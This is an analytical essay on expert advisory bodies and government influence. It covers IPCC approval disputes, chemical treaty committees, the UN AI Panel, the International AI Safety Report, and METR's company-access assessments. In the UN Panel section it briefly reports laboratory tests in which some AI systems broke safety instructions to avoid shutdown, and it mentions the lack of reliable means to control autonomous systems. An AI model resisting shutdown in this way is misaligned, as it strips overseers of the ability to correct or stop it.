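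Mach and colleagues also classified each change to the impacts summary by purpose. Of the 886 changes, the summary's authors made 598 before the meeting in response to written comments, and these mostly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made at the meeting had more to do with policy relevance, fuller lists of examples, and the emphasis and balance of expert judgements. This suggests that most of what governments contribute comes through written review, and that the week of line-by-line argument adds fewer, more political changes.

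There are reasons to be careful with this study. One of its authors, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that wrote the impacts summary, and the team decided for itself what each change was for. Field told Inside Climate News, in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, that the approval process was "a little jewel". The team did not classify the changes to the Berlin summary, where a less flattering pattern would have been most likely. Word counts also miss changes that weaken a text while making it longer, such as added qualifications. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, drawing on observers' notes of a later approval session in 2023, reported that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, among others, had succeeded in weakening that summary's message, which a word count would not have revealed.

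### A dispute about dates

Governments in the IPCC are currently divided over when to publish its next reports, not over any finding, since the reports do not exist yet. In February 2025, they agreed on the outlines of the three main reports of the seventh assessment but not on the publication dates, which they had been arguing about since January 2024 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025). A compromise with longer timelines failed that October, when the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025) called positions on both sides entrenched. Carbon Brief covered the dispute in *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, governments failed to agree on the dates for the sixth session in a row.

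Publication dates matter because of the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's periodic review of the world's progress on climate change. The second stocktake ends at the COP in late 2028 and is supposed to guide countries' next targets and climate finance. A report published by then can influence it. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three reports out in 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part.

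These arguments have some merit. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, notes that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years, and that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. A ministry with two climate specialists cannot review three enormous drafts at once. Yet the least developed countries, which have fewer specialists than India or Saudi Arabia, backed the faster schedule as a group. They may have decided that having the reports in time was worth the strain. Whatever their reason, lack of staff cannot be the main reason the camps disagree.

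By the end of the Addis Ababa session, delegates had reduced seven options to four. The last report would come out in September 2028 under the fastest option and in July 2029 under the slowest. Under all four, only the physical science report would appear before the technical phase ends. Governments spent nearly three years on this choice, which mainly decides whether the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions arrive before or after the closing summit.

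The session also ended without a budget, which left the IPCC in what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) called a "serious funding crisis". Governments met again online and agreed a budget for 2027 early on 4 December, a few weeks before the money would have run out. They put off talks on the timetable until their March meeting in Singapore (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

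Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, governments that wanted a later date have already got it, without needing a majority or an argument about the science. When a body decides everything by consensus, including its calendar, a state that prefers the default outcome can get it by refusing to agree to anything else.

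### The biodiversity platform

IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, copied most of this design. Its member governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), by Tony Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations, says an IPBES assessment cycle takes three years, compared with six or seven for the IPCC. Oweke says that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and does not report the same of IPBES. This is weak evidence, since the article is mainly about AI, but it suggests that line-by-line approval can work tolerably well when fewer governments have reason to fear the contents.

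### The Stockholm Convention votes on a pesticide

Under the chemicals treaty, a 31-member committee reviews substances, and no plenary of governments edits its sentences. Governments designate the members for their expertise in assessing or managing chemicals. When a party proposes a substance, the committee first checks whether it persists, accumulates in living things, travels far and is toxic. The committee then judges whether the substance is likely to do enough harm far from where people use it to warrant global action, looks at what controlling it would involve, and makes a recommendation to the COP. Members must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

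Endosulfan is an insecticide that farmers used on cotton, tea, coffee and many other crops. The European Union proposed listing it in 2007. India opposed the proposal. It was the largest producer, and a company owned by the Indian state was among the manufacturers. The committee could not reach consensus and turned to voting, where a recommendation needed at least two-thirds of the votes. In October 2010 it recommended a worldwide ban with some exemptions.

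The book that contains *Getting the Science (Committee) Right* (2019), a study of the UNCCD's committee, also has a chapter on the pesticide endosulfan titled "Should We Be Voting on Science?" The objection to voting has obvious appeal, since a vote in Geneva cannot change whether a pesticide persists in Arctic ice. It is stronger when governments choose the voters, because the experts' votes can then reflect their governments' positions instead of their own scientific judgment.

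But a committee that must make a recommendation needs some way to end an argument. Consensus lets the least willing member decide, and that member's consent is no better evidence about Arctic ice than a majority vote. Some of the committee's questions were not purely factual. Whether harm "warrants" global action, for example, depends on how much risk people ought to tolerate. A vote also leaves the disagreement visible, whereas readers of the Berlin summary could not tell what it had contained before.

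In April 2011 the COP accepted the recommendation and added endosulfan to the list of chemicals for elimination. It did so by consensus, with India's agreement, after settling on time-limited exemptions for particular crops and pests. Pressure within India also contributed. People in the state of Kerala had campaigned for years over illnesses they attributed to aerial spraying, and India's Supreme Court suspended production and sale about two weeks after the COP. India's agreement in Geneva also committed it to little, because a new listing binds India only if it ratifies the amendment. Still, India had lost the vote and neither left the treaty nor stopped the listing. An outvoted state will sometimes stay in a treaty, at least when it gets exemptions and the product is an ageing pesticide with substitutes.

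### Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls substances that destroy the ozone layer. One of them, methyl bromide, is a gas that growers put into the soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005, except for "critical" uses. A use counts as critical if growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market.

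Each government applies on behalf of its growers, naming the crop, the circumstances and the number of tonnes. A technical committee of methyl bromide specialists, supervised by the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, examines the request and recommends an amount. The Meeting of the Parties, the protocol's equivalent of a COP, then decides. Governments nominate the specialists, but the specialists must serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from a government or a company. Many have come from industry or agricultural research, because those are the people who know whether a substitute works.

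National interest was clearest in the size of the requests. The United States, with large strawberry and tomato growers in California and Florida, asked for more than a third of its 1991 consumption of methyl bromide for 2005, the year use was supposed to end. The parties could not settle the first round of exemptions at their regular meeting in November 2003, so they held an extraordinary one the following March. The requests then fell each year, and after about a decade the United States stopped applying.

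Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, review six environmental regimes and call the ozone treaty a rare success because ozone depletion is no longer an imminent threat. Its panels owe part of their excellent reputation to that success, so it is a little unfair to compare them with panels whose treaties had harder problems. Industry quickly found substitutes for most of the other ozone-depleting gases. The United States led both the science and the politics, and the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 frightened the public at the right moment.

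Some features of the exemption process probably helped in their own right. The questions were narrow, and others could check the answers. If growers in one country said they could not manage without methyl bromide, the committee could ask how growers of the same crop in a similar climate were managing. The parties were also arguing about tonnes, so they could compromise on an amount, and an exemption lasted only a year or two, so they could correct a generous decision at the next round. Governments fought over the recommendations openly in their own meeting, and could get their way without rewriting the experts' text.

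### Which feature predicts trouble?

Governments nominate or designate experts in all four regimes, so these cases cannot show whether the trouble is rarer where governments keep out of the choice. They chose experts this way for the methyl bromide committee, which has a good reputation, and for the endosulfan committee, which reached a finding that the largest producer disliked. The experts whose text governments cut in Berlin had come through the same nomination system. So government appointment alone is a poor predictor of trouble. It might matter more in a body whose members take instructions. The government delegates who run the IPCC and IPBES take instructions, but they approve summaries and leave experts to write the reports.

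The approval requirement is a better explanation. The same findings on international cooperation went into a chapter, which governments only had to accept, and a summary, which they had to approve. The chapter was left intact, while the summary's section on cooperation lost at least two-thirds of its text. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison on this subject. But approval can't explain why governments cut this section and lengthened most of the others that week, when the rules and the delegates present were the same. It also can't explain the fight over dates, which involves no text to approve.

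An explanation based on what governments had at stake fits all the cases. Governments cut material that affected their negotiating positions, delayed reports that might affect their targets, and argued over a pesticide and a fumigant that their own industries depended on. Andresen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a partly different set of regimes. They distinguish "benign" problems from "malign" ones, which are marked by deep political disagreement, and conclude that the design of a science committee matters but is seldom decisive. The whaling commission has had a scientific committee since the 1950s, but its member governments have not followed the scientific advice. Britain insisted for years that the evidence on acid rain and North Sea pollution was inconclusive, until scientific agreement grew.

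High stakes did not do the same damage everywhere, though. Under the Stockholm and Montreal treaties, a government with a lot to lose had to object openly, in a committee vote or a meeting of the parties, and the experts' conclusion stayed on the record. In Berlin, a government could remove the conclusion from the summary. The stakes seem to determine whether governments will fight, while the points at which they can intervene determine whether they fight over the evidence, the timing or the policy. A designer can't do much about the stakes but has a good deal of choice over where governments can intervene.

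A handful of cases is thin evidence for these conclusions, and the cases are far from a random sample. People write about the Berlin meeting and the endosulfan vote because something went wrong or looked odd, while the review committee's quick, unanimous recommendations get little attention. The famous cases are evidence that governments can delete findings they do not dispute and that an outvoted producer may go along in the end, but we can't tell from them how often either happens.

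The argument about stakes can also become circular, because it is easy to call a problem politically malign after governments have fought over it. A fair test would measure the stakes beforehand. This would be fairly simple for the Stockholm committee. A researcher could list every substance it has considered, record how much of each the members' countries produced when it was proposed, and check whether production predicted delays, votes and exemptions. For the IPCC, people who had not followed the session could mark which sentences of a draft would embarrass which governments, and the researcher could then check whether those sentences were changed or removed. Until someone runs such tests, the claim that stakes matter more than staffing is only the best interpretation of the cases. It is also the least encouraging one for a committee on frontier AI.

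## Independence from governments: the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report, the two main international bodies that assess advanced AI, both publish without government approval of the text, the step that caused the trouble in Berlin. Both count as independent, but a body can be independent of governments in some respects and not others, so it helps to examine each tie separately.

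A government can influence an expert assessment in five main ways. It may choose the experts, instruct them, employ them, pay for their meetings and staff, or approve what they write. Nearly all of these apply to an official on the desertification committee, and perhaps two apply to an IPCC author. Some also give a government more control than others, since a delegate with a right of approval can delete a sentence, whereas an employer can only give the author a reason not to write it.

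### Forty experts and no governments

The Panel originated in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which UN members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments and others would discuss policy. They settled the details in 2025. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, later wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that independence from governments had been contentious. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Global North countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

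This is one negotiator's account, and it does not suggest that the developing countries wanted to edit findings. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel, explained their position sympathetically to the General Assembly in June 2026, saying that these countries know what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Governments agreed more readily on keeping technology companies at a distance. They also wanted UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donations, to handle only logistics.

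In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a much stronger link to governments. It proposed an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. The Secretary-General would have drawn up a list of experts for the council to approve. The UN instead created a panel of 40 experts with no council of member states.

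The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's 40 members serve in their personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends a full list, giving "due consideration" to nominations from states. The Assembly then appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest. The Panel publishes one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and may add shorter thematic briefs when it considers them necessary.

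Governments can't instruct the Panel's members, but they kept some influence over it. They can question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year. They may also decide whether the Panel continues when they review the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027.

Governments also limited the Panel to the non-military domain. In June 2025, a UN General Assembly draft mentioned that domain only when describing the Compact. By 17 July, another draft applied the limit to the Panel, and the final resolution kept it. As a result, the Panel's first report leaves out military AI, along with any military side of chemical and biological misuse. These are among the subjects on which rival governments have most reason to distrust each other, and the Panel's experts cannot take them up, however independent they are.

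### The appointment

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. The 19 women and 21 men on the final list come from 37 countries. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each.

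The Assembly could have appointed the panel's members without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). About seventy of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The American representative invoked sovereignty and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The representative argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The representative also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained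 of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members, according to the Inquirer.

Only the last complaint is about procedure, and the UN could at least partly answer it. The UN lists the selection criteria, such as expertise, geography and gender balance, but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them. The objection to the UN's competence would apply to any panel it appointed. The fear of regulation is harder to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the Panel no power to make rules and which the United States had allowed to pass without a vote six months earlier.

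Ukraine had a narrower reason for abstaining. It supported the Panel and had joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative alleged that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against that expert alone. A whole-list vote stops governments from blocking individual experts they dislike, but it also lets a doubtful appointment through with 39 good ones. Six months later, Ukraine and Russia argued over experts again at the desertification COP.

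Countries split differently in the vote than in the negotiation. The developing countries' bloc spoke in favour of the panel and regretted that anyone had called a vote, even though the panel was more independent than they had asked for. The most powerful opponent was from the Global North, the side that had wanted to keep governments out.

### Rules the experts made for themselves

The resolution contains no rules for drafting reports, weighing evidence or settling disagreements. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text because it was politically expedient. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member governments decides such rules. The Panel's members, who mostly met online and had little experience of the UN, had to write their own. When they were appointed in February, Britain urged them to agree on how to write reports and handle differences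 of opinion, and to publish what they agreed.

The Panel does not appear to have published a full rulebook, but its co-chairs have described its main procedures in public. Ressa's co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Assembly in June that the members had divided into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety. Any member could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each of the seven, made urgent editorial decisions.

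At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members discussed what to do if one of them objected to a conclusion so strongly that the whole report was at risk. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse. Anyone who refused could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but could not veto the majority's view. Nobody refused. The rule is almost the reverse of the IPCC's procedure for approving summaries.

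To guard against outside pressure, members of the UN AI Panel must keep their disclosures of interests up to date and accept confidentiality arrangements. The Panel also limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents. As UN "experts on mission", members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

The resolution leaves the secretariat to the UN. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give it to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. That office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The people who help with drafting and editing are from the UN University and answer to the Panel on substance. The UN states that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

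### The preliminary report

The UN AI Panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than sixty online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa told reporters that day that the writing took about a month and a half (UN Transcripts).

The report mainly concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's means of measuring or governing them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Researchers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests some AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent.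 Private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025.

The Panel also identified questions it could not answer, including whether gains on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive. The evidence on jobs conflicts. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but the Panel considered the extent of that danger poorly understood.

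Experts from rival countries, including two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, approved all this in less than five months. Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. That is encouraging, but it was a fairly mild test, because most of the findings summarised published research and few required a member to endorse something damaging about a particular system from their own country. The disclaimer also commits members only to "broad" agreement, not to every point.

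Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people who must agree tend towards moderate positions. Experts who take no government instructions can therefore also produce a cautious common text, much like the delegations that settled on "at least 5 per cent". The Panel should still agree on a stronger text than a committee of officials would under a consensus rule, since one reluctant member cannot weaken it alone.

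The clearest record of what governments want from the Panel is the Assembly meeting in June, held before the report was public. China hoped for practical recommendations and more sharing of AI technology, and warned against an "AI iron curtain". India wanted the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate and give benefits as much attention as risks. Russia expected a politically neutral text confined to civilian uses, and asked how people could oversee AI systems that help to create their successors. The United States did not speak, according to UN Transcripts.

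Several developing countries also asked for recommendations. Bengio replied that the Panel makes none, because they would quickly politicise it and make it harder to stick to the evidence. Ressa told reporters in July that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it made no recommendations. Their absence also makes the report easier for governments to praise, and the preliminary report dwelt on the gap between rich and poor countries, which the largest group of supporters had asked it to address. The Panel will face a harder test when it reports something its supporters would rather not hear.

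The report went to the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. On 21 September, the Panel issued a thematic brief about an incident involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The subject was not on the list of possible briefs that Ressa had given the Assembly in June, and the Panel did not need a government's permission to choose it. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*).

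### Declared independence and demonstrated independence

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had asserted its independence without showing it (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They added that they had no evidence of capture. The five included a supporter of the idea, Virginia Dignum, who had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

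Money was one of the main concerns of Tucker and colleagues, who recommended pooled funding, so that no single donor's money supports a particular product, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules for when members must step aside. The Panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is private and whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The resolution requires voluntary contributions to be public. The Panel's report names the donors but does not give amounts or conditions, or distinguish cash from in-kind help. Members have declared their interests to the UN, but the report does not include the declarations. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how large any conflict might be.

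They also thought the report had played down disagreements that the Panel was supposed to document. The co-chairs had said in June that dissent stays visible, but the sign-off procedure records an objection only if it is strong enough for a member to refuse the text. Readers can't tell which claims the members dropped or softened. The Panel also hasn't published anything like the IPCC's review comments, which Crippa and Bayer used to study national ties.

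If the Panel published a record of who argued what, a member from an authoritarian country might have to answer at home for what they said. Confidential meetings protect members from their governments, but they also hide whether members are serving those governments. A reasonable compromise would be to publish interests, funding and the evidence behind disputed claims, but leave names out of the account of the discussion. The European Medicines Agency publishes members' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a committee review them.

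The resolution contains no step for governments to filter the Panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries, and the Panel states that it had full discretion over the content. Tucker and colleagues had written that it was unclear whether governments might filter the reports. Their complaint about the report's priorities is harder to answer. They found that it emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity. But without an account of how the Panel ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the membership.

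### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel and has a simpler structure. The British government commissioned it after the Bletchley summit and asked Bengio to chair it. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than a hundred contributors. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them, which is a narrower field than the UN Panel's.

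Governments take part through an advisory panel. About thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated its members, who advise on the content but cannot veto it. The writers have full discretion over the text, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. This resembles the link that developing countries wanted at the UN, since each participating government has a nominee in the process but no control over the wording.

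| Tie | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call, General Assembly appoints it | Britain chose the chair, governments nominate the advisory panel |
| Instruction | Members promise to accept none | Writers take none |
| Employment | Usual employers, including public institutions and technology firms | Mostly universities, institutes and other usual employers |
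| Funding | Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund | Mainly the British government |
| Approval of the text | No government approval, no veto for a single member | No government approval, the chair is responsible |

The UN Panel's ties are spread among many governments, while the Safety Report depends heavily on Britain. A government that distrusted Britain would have reason to prefer the Panel. The Safety Report also relies more on a single scientist, Bengio, which makes decisions quicker but also makes trust in the report depend a good deal on trust in him.

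More than thirty countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including Britain, China and the European Union. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. The chair, the secretariat and the basic division of labour had stayed the same, but the American administration had changed, which probably explains the decision better than any weakness in the report's independence. Backing the report does not commit a government to its findings.

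The two bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of risks, and the Panel's preliminary report cites it repeatedly, for example on the dilemma of making policy before there is enough evidence. A finding that appears in both therefore can't be treated as two independent conclusions. A sceptical foreign ministry would want to know what evidence the Panel examined for itself.

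### An expert on the state's payroll

In many countries, most leading scientists work for public universities or state laboratories. Excluding everyone with a state salary would leave the UN Panel with few members from some regions and more from private companies. People on state salaries also differ in how freely they can speak. A professor with tenure can publish a finding that embarrasses the government, while a manager at a state-owned company that develops AI may have to defend the company's interests. A sensible test is whether the employer would gain or lose from a finding, and whether it could punish the member for it.

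International law gives UN experts some protection even against their own governments. In the 1980s, Romania stopped one of its nationals, Dumitru Mazilu, from travelling to Geneva to present a report he was preparing for the UN on human rights and youth. The International Court of Justice advised in 1989 that the legal immunities of experts on mission applied to Mazilu, and that experts can generally rely on them against their home state. But immunity cannot restore a lost promotion or research grant. Crippa and Bayer blamed career incentives like these for favouritism among IPCC authors.

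The UN Panel has removed one route for this kind of favouritism by not taking formal comments from governments on its drafts. A member who wants to please a government can still do so in a working group, where outsiders cannot see it. Collective drafting helps, since members from 36 other countries can challenge a sentence that seems to favour a government. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian member concerned a relationship rather than the text, and the Panel could best answer it by publishing the member's declaration and saying which discussions the member would sit out.

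The UN does not pay Panel members, so they depend on their usual employers. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* points out that this could make it hard to recruit experts from Global South institutions that are already short of resources. Paying them would make them less dependent on their employers, including governments, but the pay would need funding, and much of the Panel's support currently comes from three governments.

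### Experts who work for AI companies

Four of the UN Panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The European Union (2025) has stricter rules for the scientific panel that supports its AI law, whose experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Oxford proposal would have kept people with direct industry ties off the main committee, but an additional recommendation would have allowed up to three in each working group.

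Company researchers know how frontier systems work and can spot a naive reading of a test result. The Panel can make only limited use of this knowledge, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research and a member cannot easily cite an employer's unpublished results. That limit does not remove the conflict of interest. Four members out of forty cannot outvote the others or block a report, so the main danger is that colleagues defer to them on technical questions. Tucker and colleagues raised a related problem that would remain if all four resigned: the report relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, despite its own warning that developers largely test their own systems.

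Ties to a company can also align a member's interests with a government's. An employee of an American AI company may share the US government's interest in the industry's success without being instructed by any official. The promise to refuse government instructions does not address this. The resolution's limit of two members per affiliation stops a single company from dominating, but several companies in one country can have similar interests in a finding.

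### A government that rejects the body anyway

Two US nationals sit on the UN Panel, and neither registered a dissent from the preliminary report. That did not commit the US government to anything. If they had been officials acting under government instructions, they would probably have refused to sign or stayed away.

Some of the American objections, such as the fear of authoritarian influence and the complaint about selection, concern independence, and more transparency might weaken them. But the United States also withheld its backing from the Safety Report, which has no UN mandate and is run from the capital of a close ally. Better design can help with doubts about a report's independence, but it can do little about a government's dislike of the subject or its objection to international bodies in general.

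American officials can still use the reports privately, but their government's rejection prevents the findings from serving as common ground between the United States and China, even if the two countries' scientists are willing to agree. A committee of officials would let the United States block the text, which might make membership more attractive. But a government that denies the UN's authority over AI would object to a UN committee of officials for much the same reason it objects to one of scientists.

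## Access and competence: what judging frontier AI requires

The UN AI Panel, like the IPCC, works mainly from published research. This hardly restricts climate science, because an author who doubts a temperature record can download the station data and recalculate it. Someone assessing land degradation can compare decades of free satellite images with field studies. The evidence has gaps, especially in poor countries, but no company can stop scientists from studying the land.

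Frontier AI companies control most of what an assessor would want to see. Their strongest models are often unreleased, and they keep the records of how they trained a model, what went wrong when people used it, and how much it is helping to build the next one.

Evidence from inside a company can change conclusions about AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument becomes untenable once the company's internal models are included.

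### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has had about as much access as any outsider. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for it. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

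METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index that combines scores on many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

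Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and the report discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Midway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

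METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but they can't assume the worst, as they could if a government hid a test result, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to withhold this evidence whether it was reassuring or alarming.

The investigation was still worthwhile because it produced a correction that nobody could have made from the public text. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated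 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's other work in 2026 shows how much the terms of access vary.

| METR's work | What it could examine | The company's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot risk assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | The most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | Some redaction, but none that mattered to the conclusions unless the report noted it |
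| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Company scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could review and edit, METR signed off the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, October | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the key evidence |

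Deep access does not always lead to heavy redaction. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competing companies let the same outsiders use their best internal models. METR (2026) acknowledged that the September test relied mainly on what the company supplied. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only a document to work from. They made minor wording changes after the company commented but kept their conclusions.

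All of this depended on the companies' consent. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A treaty could remove that worry by obliging each host state to compel its companies to cooperate. Some Americans already want their own government to use such powers, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. But a company that hides its methods from readers of METR's report for fear of helping competitors would have a much stronger objection to showing them to delegates from China, and its government would probably agree. A committee of officials might therefore see less of the evidence than METR did, even with a better legal claim to it.

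### What Britain could confirm

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. They did not name the companies or the algorithms. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

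The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). His agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. The prime minister's office also endorsed the NSA's assessment (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026).

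Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods. They also said that the flaws do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

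The governments that were not briefed in December had nothing to examine, whereas any country with a few good cryptographers could have examined either of the results Anthropic published in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anybody could verify the HAWK attack by running the code against a weakened version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check, because even when a computer has checked the proof, an expert has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

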